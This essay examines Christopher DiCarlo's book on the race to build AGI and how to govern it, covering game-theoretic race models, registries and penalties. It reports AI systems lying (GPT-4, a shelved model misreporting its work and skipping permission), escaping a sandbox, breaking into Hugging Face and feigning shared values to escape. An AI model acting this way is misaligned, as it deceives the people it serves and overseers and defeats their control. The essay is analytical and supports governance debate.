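# Christopher DiCarlo's "Building a God": the AGI race and how to govern it

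## What is "Building a God", and who wrote it?

*Building a God*, subtitled *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Race to Control It*, is a book for general readers by Christopher DiCarlo, a Canadian philosopher and ethicist. Prometheus Books, an imprint of Globe Pequot, published it in January 2025. DiCarlo argues that technology companies and governments are racing to build a machine far more intelligent than any person, and that nobody knows how such a machine will behave. He wants an international agreement in place before anyone succeeds, with a registry of who is building what and penalties for developers who break the rules.

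In the 1990s, DiCarlo tried to get a machine of this kind built but could not raise the money. He went on to a career teaching people how to reason, until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted him to return to the subject. The book reflects both interests, combining a warning about AI with a course in critical thinking.

### A teacher of critical thinking

Most of DiCarlo's earlier books are about how to argue well. *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass*, which he calls his best-seller, is a guide to asking the right questions, and *So You Think You Can Think* (2020) is about holding intelligent conversations and getting along. He also runs a consulting business, Critical Thinking Solutions. According to Six Pixels of Separation's introduction to a podcast interview, *Christopher DiCarlo On AI, Ethics, And The Hope We Get It Right*, he has taught critical thinking in prisons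 and boardrooms. VoiceAmerica's speaker profile, *Christopher DiCarlo PhD*, lists schools in Guatemala, Rwanda, Uganda and Ghana as having adopted his teaching programme. In 2024 DiCarlo told the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen that getting critical thinking into Ontario schools had been the toughest thing in his career, and the successes he could point to were some pilot projects under the province's Liberal Party.

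DiCarlo was teaching in the biology department of the University of Toronto's Mississauga campus and at the Life Institute of Toronto Metropolitan University when *Building a God* came out in 2025, according to the publisher's page for the book. His scholarly papers range from bioethics to cognitive evolution, the study of how human thinking evolved, and according to his website he once held a visiting post in anthropology at Harvard. He is trained as a philosopher and brings to AI long practice at analyzing arguments. Readers who want an engineer's account of how the systems work will need another source.

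DiCarlo is Senior Researcher and Ethicist at Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies how to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Its researchers work out how the technology might develop, draft policies for governments and explain the dangers to the public. It has staff in Britain, the United States, Canada and Portugal.

DiCarlo did much of that last job. *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes the book as the largest project so far of Convergence Analysis' AI Awareness programme, which also produced 23 episodes of DiCarlo's podcast, *All Thinks Considered*, and two introductory courses on AI ethics. The organisation put $40,000 of its $950,000 budget for 2024 into publicity for the book. Its money comes from philanthropists and grant-makers who worry about the most extreme risks from AI. The book is therefore in part campaign literature, and DiCarlo is open about this.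 He described his job to Jacobsen as banging a gong as loudly as possible, because people have a right to know what is going on.

### The OSTOK Project

DiCarlo made his first attempt at AI as a doctoral student and called it the OSTOK Project. Robert Bernstein explains that the letters stand for "Onion Skin Theory of Knowledge" in his report on a talk DiCarlo gave to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara. The report, *Building a God*, has the same title as DiCarlo's book.

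DiCarlo planned to build what he calls an inference machine. An inference is a conclusion drawn from facts already in hand, and he thinks genius is largely a gift for inference, because a genius sees connections in the information that everyone else has missed. He reasoned that since people build telescopes to see far and microscopes to see small things, they could also build a big brain that thinks better than they do. He hoped the machine would find cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease and make sense of climate change. In the Santa Barbara talk, he added that it was meant to help legislators. One question he would like it to answer is why Canadians have what he believes is the highest rate of bowel cancer.

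DiCarlo took the idea to academics and politicians, hoping it would bring Canada recognition. Everyone told him it was a good idea, but nobody funded it. He was already uneasy about what such a machine might do. He wrote an article for an engineering journal on the need to keep it in a "box" so that it could not get out and do harm, and he drafted an international accord for the United Nations or some independent body to develop. The book's governance proposals grew out of that accord. All of this comes from DiCarlo's own account, given some thirty years later.

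ChatGPT changed DiCarlo's mind about the timing. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023), an article in a *Humanist Perspectives* special issue to which DiCarlo also contributed, reports that it had 100 million active users a little over two months later. He had planned to spend the rest of his life promoting critical thinking, but he told Jacobsen that people in the field now saw that a very powerful AI was "more like four years away" rather than at least forty. In Santa Barbara he gave the earlier estimate as a hundred years. The two figures do not match, and neither should be taken as a careful forecast, but in both accounts a problem he had left for later generations had become one for his own.

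DiCarlo still expects the medical discoveries, and he rejects the label of doomsayer. He objects to how other people are now building what he once wanted to build, much faster than he thinks wise and without the box.

### Why a "god"?

The title reverses the old religious stories, in which, as DiCarlo put it to Jacobsen, the gods exist first and hand down rules that people must obey. With AI, people are making the god, and they have to decide what morals to give it before it becomes powerful enough to do without people. If they get this wrong, it may turn vengeful or come to regard human beings as a quaint part of the past.

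DiCarlo uses "god" to mean a machine with such power and knowledge that it could answer all our questions and its abilities would look like magic to us. Such a machine would not necessarily be good, which is why the question of rules is urgent. The Publishers Weekly reviewer identifies the central question of *Building a God* as how to build a superintelligent machine "that only helps us and can never harm us".

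DiCarlo is a secular humanist. His 2025 essay for the magazine Humanist Perspectives, *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, quotes a declaration of humanist principles according to which morality needs no source outside humanity. On that view, people wrote the old gods' commandments, just as they would write the instructions for an AI. But the god in DiCarlo's metaphor would actually exist, and could follow its instructions or ignore them. The producers of the podcast Keen On America drew a similar comparison in summarizing their interview with him, asking whether AI is the latest chapter in a long history of creating an all-knowing God.

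DiCarlo also describes a more modest version of the project, which he calls building "AGI angels". An angel would be a powerful system that does one thing, such as planning the best possible trip to California, and could never pursue any other goal. Some people in the field think the world should stop there. DiCarlo reports the objection that somebody will eventually combine the angels because they want a god that does everything.

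### The basic terms

DiCarlo sorts AI into three kinds. *Artificial narrow intelligence* (ANI) does only the tasks its makers built it for. His example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans the floor and goes back to its dock, since its program covers nothing else.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) equals or surpasses people across most mental tasks. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is far more intelligent than any person, and this is the "god" of the title. In the Humanist Perspectives essay DiCarlo compares the gap between ASI and us to the gap between us and ants. (He disclosed in a note that he had put the second half of that essay through Anthropic's model Claude, asking it to mix his own style with those of Carl Sagan and Christopher Hitchens. The ideas are safer to attribute to him than the phrasing.)

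DiCarlo does not always keep the three categories distinct. He described AGI to Jacobsen as superior to humans "in every way", which is nearly a description of ASI. In Santa Barbara, on Bernstein's account, he described AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do, only much faster, and that can act on its own and improve itself. The line between narrow AI and AGI is also unclear. In the essay, DiCarlo classes today's chatbots as narrow AI, yet he also writes that within five years they rose from high-school to doctoral level in mathematics, biology, coding and general knowledge. Systems with that range don't fit easily in the same category as a vacuum cleaner. The three labels alone don't show how far AI has progressed.

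*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human values. To show how it can fail, DiCarlo uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which someone tells an AI to make paperclips as efficiently as possible. At first the AI makes excellent paperclips and seems to share its owners' values. Then the raw material runs low. The AI still has its one instruction, and human bodies contain material it could turn into paperclips, so it finds ways to deceive people and eventually kill them.

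The paperclip machine is neither malicious nor disobedient. Its owners left something out of the instruction, and nothing in the machine supplied what was missing. A Roomba also has a single purpose, but it is harmless because its *abilities* are narrow. The paperclip machine is dangerous because it combines a narrow goal with very broad abilities. Likewise, the trip-planning angel's safety would depend on how little it could do, and hardly at all on how modest its assignment sounded.

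Adding the missing rule may not be enough for the owners, as DiCarlo shows with a second example, from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. A man tells his spaceship to keep his granddaughter Summer safe while he is away. A stranger bangs on the hull, and the ship kills him. Summer, horrified, orders it not to do that again. When the next stranger comes, the ship paralyses his legs. The ship has obeyed both rules, and the result is still monstrous. People writing a list of prohibitions would have to foresee every such case, and they would need a longer list for a more inventive machine.

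*Containment* means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whether or not it is aligned. For example, DiCarlo wanted a box for OSTOK to stop outsiders from hacking in and the machine from getting out. In the interview, he said developers should try to align the machine, try to control it if they can't align it, and at least be able to contain it if control fails. He counts "boxing" as a form of control, so control and containment overlap a good deal. The order still matters for his case because he doubts that anyone can yet promise alignment.

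*Existential risk*, or "X-risk", is the risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. DiCarlo distinguishes it from harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which take up most of the official discussion in Britain, Europe, the United States and China. Only some of the dangers he describes are existential in this strict sense. For example, he often mentions the possibility that a hostile state could use AI to shut down another country's electricity, which would be a disaster, but one the country could recover from.

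### The plan of the book

DiCarlo outlined the book for Jacobsen some months before it appeared. It has two parts of three chapters each. Part I, "AI and What You Should Know", covers the history of AI, its benefits and its harms. Part II, "AI and What You Can Do About It", opens with chapter 4, "Critical Thinking and Ethical Reasoning", which draws on DiCarlo's earlier career. In it he teaches what he calls the ABCs: argument (whether your premises support your conclusion), biases (your own and other people's), and context (the background and circumstances of a claim). He then introduces the main ethical theories, so that readers who feel that some use of AI is wrong can explain why.

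The rest of DiCarlo's *Building a God* covers governance and the future. According to the publisher's longer description, its questions include who should set the ethical rules for AI and what should happen when somebody refuses to follow them.

The book's order reflects DiCarlo's method. It presents the cases for and against AI, then the tools for weighing them, and finally his proposals. His public lectures follow a similar order. In Santa Barbara he went through ten benefits, from better diagnosis to help for disabled people, and then ten dangers, ending with existential risk, before turning to what the audience could do.

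The book assumes no technical knowledge, and Convergence Analysis describes it as a 352-page guide for a general audience. DiCarlo wants to reach these readers for political reasons. He told Jacobsen that only about 400 people were working to raise the alarm and that most of the world had no idea what was happening. If a machine escaped its makers, he said, the public would be furious to learn that it had never had a say. In his view, people must understand the subject themselves before they can vote for politicians who understand it.

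So he asks them to learn and then to take actions that anyone can take. Bernstein reports that in Santa Barbara, DiCarlo recommended trying out the chatbots, reading as much as possible about new developments, boycotting social media platforms you dislike, talking to friends, relatives and politicians, and voting strategically.

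## Why does DiCarlo think there is a race, and where could it lead?

DiCarlo thinks the companies and governments trying to build AGI are moving faster than they would without rivals. He argues that the first to reach AGI gains an enormous lead, that the rivals distrust one another, and that nobody punishes haste. He concludes from this that all of them will speed up, whatever they think about the danger.

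### The prize, the distrust and the missing referee

In *AI Is About to Outthink Humans*, an article for the Canadian magazine Maclean's, DiCarlo writes that "whoever gets there first wins", because the winner will own a machine that can tell people how to build all other machines. He cites the writer and podcaster Sam Harris's idea that the winner would be fifty years ahead of everyone else. He also predicts that the race will produce the first trillionaires.

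To win the race, DiCarlo writes, Sam Altman is building a Stargate computing centre in Texas that will be larger than Central Park, and Mark Zuckerberg is building two data centres that will each be close to the size of Manhattan. Dario Amodei's Anthropic is developing a project with Amazon whose first stage covers 1,200 acres in Indiana. Sites this large are good evidence that the companies expect a huge return. They are weak evidence that the return goes to whoever finishes first, since a company might spend as much for a share of a very large market. A fifty-year lead would also require that rivals be unable to copy or steal the machine or hire away the people who built it.

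The evidence for distrust is easier to find. DiCarlo told Jacobsen that competition drives the companies because China is a threat and nobody wants Iran or North Korea to build AGI first. Before the November 2024 American election, he also predicted that a Trump government would "open up the floodgates" to stay ahead of China. In a video for the website Big Think, Harris asks what a hostile totalitarian society would do with godlike power. He thinks the only real way out is a world in which Americans and Chinese no longer fear each other.

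On the third premise, *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence* (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025) describes how private industry is hurrying towards AGI without adequate oversight. DiCarlo adds a motive that has little to do with money. He suspects that men like Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg want to be the pioneers of AGI, and that each believes, like King Kong's captors, that he can keep it safely under control.

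A small example shows how the premises lead to the conclusion. Two developers, A and B, each choose between caution and racing. Higher numbers represent better results. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from DiCarlo.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. B faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious.

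With these payoffs, A would race even if it were certain that B would be cautious, because the prize for racing alone is so large. The race therefore doesn't depend on distrust, but it does depend on the lack of any punishment. A fine of more than 1 point for racing would make caution the better choice in both columns, which is the role of DiCarlo's penalties.

DiCarlo insists that nobody knows whether the winner could control the machine, which is a reason to think the prize is smaller. Suppose the risk of losing control cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. Now A should be cautious if B is cautious (3 against 2) and race only if B races (1 against 0), so distrust becomes important. Caution is the better bet whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to be cautious. Developers in that position could agree to slow down, provided each could check on the other.

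So whether a company races depends largely on what it believes. A company that is sure it can contain its machine expects a payoff of 4 and races, while one that shares DiCarlo's doubts expects something closer to 2 and seeks an agreement. Neither calculation includes the public, who would share the danger.

DiCarlo compares the racers to drivers in heavy traffic who keep changing lanes to get ahead and end up slowing everyone down. The comparison shows how moves that help individual drivers can leave all of them worse off. But drivers win no prize for getting home first, and those behind lose a few minutes at most. DiCarlo's argument depends on such a prize, because without one a developer would have much less reason to take risks. The drivers' haste also makes everyone late, whereas haste among AI developers brings AGI sooner and leaves less time to make it safe. A land rush would be a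 better comparison, because the first rider to reach a plot keeps it, so everyone hurries.

### Three routes to AGI, and how soon

DiCarlo described three schools of thought to Jacobsen about how anyone will reach AGI, and he does not claim to know which is right.

The scaling camp expects to reach AGI with more computing power, more data and enough energy. It has the best evidence of the three camps, because language models have risen quickly from high-school to doctoral level, a point DiCarlo repeats in Maclean's. He also often recalls the sceptics who said that a computer would never be much good at chess, then *Jeopardy!*, then Go. Computers went on to win at all three, which shows that confident predictions of failure have a bad record. Those wins support scaling less strongly, because the programs were specialised systems built in quite different ways.

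The embodiment camp holds that a machine will never think like a human until it has a body, or at least some experience of moving through space and time. DiCarlo offers no experiment to support this, and the progress of chatbots without bodies counts against it. The camp may still be right about *human-like* thought, but a machine could match people on most mental tasks without a body or any experience of movement.

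The third camp wants a collective. A thousand systems would work independently, and all of them would learn whatever any one of them learned. DiCarlo compares this to the Borg, the hive mind in *Star Trek*. The advantage is that software can be copied, while people have to teach each new generation from scratch. He does not explain why pooling the knowledge of many limited systems should produce a general one.

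In 2024, DiCarlo told Jacobsen that people expected AGI in 2 to 10 years, or between 2026 and 2034. He was summarising other people's guesses, and he named no survey and described no method. The Maclean's article also reports that most people predict AGI "within a few years". Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly thinks superintelligence is only a few years away on current trends. DiCarlo's forecast is hard to test, however, because his definition of AGI shifts, and a machine could meet the easier standard years before the harder one.

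His estimate of the danger has the same weakness. He puts the likelihood of harm to humankind at 5 to 20%, "when you take all the estimations, predictions, and forecasting." He does not say whose estimates these are, what period they cover, or whether "harm" means extinction or something milder. The figure falls between the views he treats as the extremes, those of the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees nothing to worry about, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the machine to kill everyone.

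DiCarlo's practical argument does not depend on a precise number. He says even a 5% risk would be reason enough to take precautions, and most people would indeed refuse to board a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing. But if AGI would cure cancer, as he hopes, then each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk.

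### The futures he considers

In the best future DiCarlo describes, everyone shares the benefits of AI. He expects AI to compare a patient's scan with a million others in a few seconds, and he hopes for surgery without scalpels, in which tiny biodegradable robots find a tumour, destroy it and dissolve. He also expects personal tutors for children who now fall behind, and breakthroughs in fusion energy and carbon capture. Some of this progress is already under way, such as the discovery of new materials and proteins.

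Even a fairly good future worries DiCarlo a little. In Maclean's he asks when readers last used a paper map to drive somewhere unfamiliar. People stopped navigating for themselves because a device did it better, and he fears they could give up other decisions just as casually, even if no machine ever rebels.

The other futures depend on who ends up with the machine. One company might keep it and become a monopoly, or the military might take it over. Both outcomes follow naturally from the race argument, because a machine valuable enough to start a race also gives a company reason to keep it and the military reason to seize it.

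AGI might instead spread to many states, as nuclear weapons did. When DiCarlo spoke to Jacobsen, he wondered whether governments could track advanced chips as they track uranium. "Maybe yes, maybe no", he said, since there may be ways around the controls. He credits the threat of mutual destruction with keeping the nuclear powers in line, but he doubts that it would work again. In the Keen On America interview, he argued that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which lie dormant until somebody operates them, because it could destroy humanity without anyone's help. Deterrence depends on leaders fearing retaliation, so it might not restrain a machine acting alone.

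If AGI has many owners, one of them is likely to be hostile. DiCarlo imagines North Korea asking its AI how to shut down the electricity grids of countries the regime dislikes. This AI does exactly what its owner asks, so aligning it better with its owner's wishes would make matters worse.

A world of specialised "AGI angels" looks safer than one with a single "AGI god", but it is hard to see how it would survive the race DiCarlo describes. A developer who built only specialised systems would lose customers to one who went further. On the collective route to AGI, connecting the specialised systems would also be enough to create the "god".

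### Three ways to lose control

DiCarlo most fears futures in which nobody effectively controls the AGI, and he describes three ways this could happen.

The first is misalignment, as with Bostrom's paperclip maker, where the machine pursues a goal that its owners stated badly. The article in Maclean's gives three early signs. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter. In 2023 Microsoft's Sydney declared its love for users and tried to break up marriages, and OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to get help with a puzzle meant to keep robots out. These cases are not equally strong evidence. Tay mostly shows what happens when users set out to corrupt a chatbot, and GPT-4 was being tested in an experiment. But GPT-4 did lie to get something done, which is the behaviour DiCarlo fears on a larger scale.

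His second route is consciousness. DiCarlo was already worried about this in 2016, when he wrote about "emergent consciousness" and what he called the Frankenstein Effect in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. He asks whether a machine that became self-aware would let people turn it off. The Publishers Weekly reviewer complains about the book's suggestion that AGI might gain consciousness "by means unspecified" and then disobey its programmed ethics.

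The complaint is fair, and consciousness is also neither necessary nor sufficient for the danger. A machine with no inner life might resist being switched off because it could not then finish its task, while a conscious machine might be content to obey. Safety depends on what the system can do and what it is trying to achieve, so DiCarlo could drop consciousness from his case and lose very little.

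DiCarlo calls the third route *technoselection*, his own term, and it is the most original part of his argument. For most of the history of life, natural selection determined which creatures survived and reproduced. Then people began artificial selection, breeding plants and animals for traits they liked. In technoselection, machines choose the traits of their successors.

DiCarlo calls this change Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals could pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Giraffes cannot decide to have children with longer necks, so longer necks take many generations to become common, but an AI could identify its own shortcomings and specify the improvement in the next version. "Engineering" might be a plainer word, but the point about speed holds. If each version is also better at designing versions, the process could run from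 AGI to ASI very quickly, a takeoff that Yudkowsky calls "foom".

DiCarlo writes in Maclean's that the system could break into power grids and water-treatment plants, copy itself thousands of times, hire human helpers and pretend to share human values until it had escaped.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that nobody observed sustained self-improvement of this kind between 2023 and 2025. That is a reasonable reading of those three years, but it does not show what later systems will do. AI now does a growing share of the work of building new AI. For technoselection in DiCarlo's sense, machines would also have to decide what the next generation should be like, and so far people in the laboratories make that decision. They can reject a model whose traits they dislike, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

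### Does "when, not if" follow?

In an early description of the book, the publisher said that a machine far more intelligent than people was inevitable "given enough computing power, data, and time", and that it appeared to be a matter of when, not if. The publisher later wrote, slightly more carefully, that this "seems not just possible, but inevitable".

DiCarlo was even more careful with Jacobsen, saying that AI systems will reach AGI *if* developers keep adding computing power and data, and *if* that is enough. Later in the interview, he called it "a when not an if". That phrase, like the word "inevitable", drops both conditions. Yet he admits that he doesn't know whether scaling will be enough or which of the three routes will work. He also recalls the "AI winters", when earlier waves of enthusiasm ended in disappointment. Adding "given enough time" makes the claim harder to refute but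 nearly uninformative, because no delay could count against it.

The race argument is meant to establish the first condition. If nobody can risk stopping, developers will keep going. But DiCarlo also wants an international agreement with the power to shut down anyone who goes too far too fast. If such a body is possible, then people can choose whether to continue, and AGI is not inevitable. He can consistently believe that AGI is *likely* unless governments act, and this weaker claim gives his readers a better reason to do something about it.

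James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the stronger claim, that AGI is inevitable, does damage. In his Noema essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), he observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He writes that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). DiCarlo is not selling AI and does ask that question, but when he tells audiences that AGI is coming whatever they do, he repeats a message that suits the companies he criticises.

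Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, takes a middle position, arguing that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can postpone it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's proposal to delay it until 2040, which would replace the race with a decade or more of slower development. Being able to decide when superintelligence arrives would be enough for most of what DiCarlo wants.

### Brakes and warnings in 2026

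DiCarlo complained in 2024 that "nobody's putting the brakes on". Two years later one of the leading companies did, more than once.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A second pause followed in September, which KQED reported under the headline *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, this pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

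During that second pause, OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October, according to the Reuters story that CNA carried as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and had not done, and worse about asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. This is better evidence of misalignment than Tay or Sydney, because the company found the faults in its own tests and cancelled a launch because of them.

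So DiCarlo's "nobody" is out of date, but the race has not stopped. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes this pace as "breakneck speed". By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*.

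OpenAI paused alone, which a company that always did better by racing would not have done. Its conduct fits the version of the example with the smaller prize, in which a developer is willing to slow down but would much prefer its rivals to do the same. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with other laboratories, and that agreement might be hard to reach. The same month, Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). DiCarlo was wrong that no company would slow down, but he did describe the difficulty companies have in slowing down together.

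DiCarlo also told Jacobsen that people would not see the leap to superintelligence coming and would get no second chance. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the independent evaluator METR investigated it in August. People noticed the break-in and still had control of the systems afterwards. That counts against the idea that serious trouble would come without warning, though a system clever enough to hide its intentions might give none. OpenAI's first pause came the month after the break-in, and the second lasted less than two weeks.

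## What ethics and what governance does he propose?

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that two ethical questions need answers. The first is which rules should bind the people who build AI while they work, and the second is which principles they should put into the machine. A scrupulous company could still give its machine bad principles by mistake, as the owners of the paperclip maker did. A court can't fine a superintelligence as it can a company, so whatever restrains the machine has to be in place before anyone switches it on.

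### Arguments first, theories afterwards

DiCarlo's method starts with the ABCs (argument, biases and context) and turns to ethical theory only afterward. An example, though not one of DiCarlo's, is the claim that an American company must build AGI quickly because otherwise China will. The argument has a gap, because even if China would otherwise get there first, the conclusion follows only if an American winner could control the machine, and DiCarlo insists that nobody knows whether it could. The executive who makes the claim may be biased by owning shares in the company, and the listener by a dislike of executives. The context includes facts such as who makes the chips and who may buy them.

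The next step is to use ethical theory to ask what would make the decision right or wrong. A utilitarian (DiCarlo's example is the philosopher Peter Singer) wants the greatest good for the greatest number, so the answer depends on the odds of a cure for cancer and the odds of a disaster. Someone who starts from rights objects that the developers are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. A virtue ethicist looks for a mean between two faults, here perhaps recklessness and timidity.

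These theories can give different answers, and the method does not rank them. DiCarlo looks instead for a principle that all ethical systems share. His candidates are a rule against doing harm and the golden rule, versions of which he finds in religions worldwide. He connects the two by arguing that the machine should not harm others because it would not want to harm itself.

That argument assumes that the machine wants something for itself. The humanist declaration that DiCarlo quotes in Humanist Perspectives grounds morality in the ability of living things to suffer and flourish. A machine without that ability has no experience of harm to generalise from, so "treat others as you would wish to be treated" gives it no guidance. The rule against harm is safer because it does not depend on the machine's own feelings. But it needs a definition of harm, and the spaceship that paralysed a stranger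 to keep Summer safe shows how badly that definition can go wrong.

The golden rule works much better for the builders. Each developer would like its rival to be cautious, so by the rule each should be cautious too. If both obey, they escape the prisoner's dilemma, but a developer that obeys alone loses to the one that races.

DiCarlo also mentions using today's AI systems to help draft the ethics before anyone builds a superintelligent system, an idea he credits to the engineer Eric Drexler and others. This seems reasonable as long as people can read the draft and see what is wrong with it.

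### The hard case of autonomous weapons

DiCarlo points out that autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person deciding each time, are a problem for his own rules. Their makers intend them to harm, so the no-harm rule, read strictly, forbids all of them. Most governments would want an exception for self-defence, and somebody would then have to decide what counts as self-defence, because the rule doesn't define it.

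The golden rule works even worse as an instruction to the weapon. A drone that explodes on its target destroys itself by design, so treating others as it treats itself would give it no reason to spare them. The rule still has some force for the general who orders the drones. If she would hate the enemy to have them, she has a reason not to build them, but she also suspects that the enemy is building them anyway.

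A developer's own government may obstruct its efforts to follow a no-harm rule. Anthropic sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Rules for AI developers will therefore not achieve much unless they also bind governments.

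### The accord

In the 1990s, during the OSTOK Project, DiCarlo drafted an accord that every country would join. It would require developers to register what they were building and where, to be open about their work, and to answer for it. An international body could punish anyone who went too far too fast, if necessary by shutting down their work.

The reasoning behind the last part is Hobbesian. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people with no common power over them will live in fear and strike first, even if all of them would prefer peace. They can put little trust in one another's promises until someone can enforce them, so they have good reason to set up a sovereign who can. The developers DiCarlo describes are in much the same position. But Hobbes also observed that sovereigns relate to one another as people did before they had a sovereign, and he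 proposed no super-sovereign to rule over them, whereas DiCarlo's accord needs something close to one.

He doubts, with good reason, that the United Nations could play this part. Binding UN sanctions come from the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, each have a veto.

### Why a registry needs penalties

The two-developer example shows what the registry and the penalties do for each other. Racing gains a developer 1 point whatever its rival does. Suppose that an international body catches a racer with probability *p* and imposes a penalty of *F* points. The racer then expects to lose *p* × *F*, and caution is the better choice only if

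*p* × *F* > 1

With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection must exceed one half. With a penalty of 10, it need only exceed one in ten. If the chance is zero, because nobody knows who is building what, no penalty is large enough. A perfect registry with no penalty also fails, because nobody would have a reason to stop even if the race were public knowledge.

DiCarlo's colleagues at Convergence Analysis reached a similar view. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) warn that a registry may be neither accurate nor useful without consequences for those who ignore it. Under their proposal, developers would report, among other things, a model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security and the results of any safety tests, and would check the entry twice a year. Those who failed to register would pay a share of their annual turnover as a fine.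 The main pressure to register, though, would come from customers. Businesses would also face fines for using powerful unregistered models, so developers who didn't register would lose sales.

This scheme is much milder than DiCarlo's accord. Each government would run its own registry, and developers would need no licence, because the authors think safety testing is still too immature to support one. They also want most entries kept confidential, since full openness could give away trade secrets or help careless developers catch up, which would make the race worse. DiCarlo's demand for transparency needs the same qualification, because inspectors may have to see things that the public and competitors should not.

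The milder scheme also falls short of DiCarlo's aim of knowing who is working on what, because developers would only have to register a model before releasing it to the public. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in August 2026 was unreleased, so the Convergence scheme would not have required OpenAI to register it.

A fine on turnover would also do little to stop a developer who believes in the prize. The heaviest fines under Europe's data-protection law are 4% of turnover, and McKernon and colleagues calculate that Meta's record €1.2 billion fine in 2023 came to about 2%. DiCarlo, following Sam Harris, puts the winner's lead at 500,000 years in the Humanist Perspectives essay, but at fifty years in Maclean's. A company that believed either number would willingly pay 4%. To deter it, the penalty would have to take away the prize by shutting down the company's computers before it finished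 building AGI, because a company that already had AGI would be in a strong position to refuse a fine.

Developers who share DiCarlo's doubts about controlling AGI are easier to govern, because they will be cautious if they expect their rivals to be. A trustworthy registry could give them that assurance almost by itself, and penalties would be needed mainly for false reports.

### Are chips like uranium?

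DiCarlo models the international body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. He asks for an AI regulator of similar scope in a note to the Humanist Perspectives essay, and the publisher's description of the book raises the same possibility. Mitch Joel, the host of Six Pixels of Separation, sums up the proposal as a kind of "Geneva Conventions" for AI, or an IAEA for algorithms. But the Geneva Conventions set rules for conduct in war and leave most of the enforcement to the states that signed them, while the IAEA sends inspectors.

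Inspectors need something they can count, and DiCarlo suggests advanced chips, which, like uranium, have few suppliers. Nvidia designs the best ones and Taiwan makes them, so a government that controls exports has some idea of who is getting them. The largest computing centres, such as Stargate in Texas, are also hard to hide.

The comparison between chips and uranium weakens once the chips are running. An inspector can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is, but a hall full of chips looks much the same whether it is forecasting the weather or training an AGI. Each bomb also has to contain uranium, whereas a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls then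 work only at the right chokepoints. Counting chips could therefore help identify who can train a very large model, but it would be little help in identifying who can run one that somebody else has released.

The IAEA is a discouraging example when it comes to punishment. It cannot punish states and has to refer serious violations to the Security Council. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. If a small, poor country could do that, it is hard to see who would shut down a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

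Great powers might still deter each other without a sovereign. Suppose the two developers in the example are the United States and China, and they choose again every year. If one races and the other finds out, the other also races the next year, and the cheat's payoff falls from 3 to 1, a penalty of 2 that requires no court. As before, the chance of detection must be greater than one half, so the registry would matter even if the international body had no power to punish. But if the first to reach AGI takes everything, as DiCarlo believes, a country might cheat once and never face retaliation. Such an enormous lead for the winner would make the accord both more urgent and harder to enforce.

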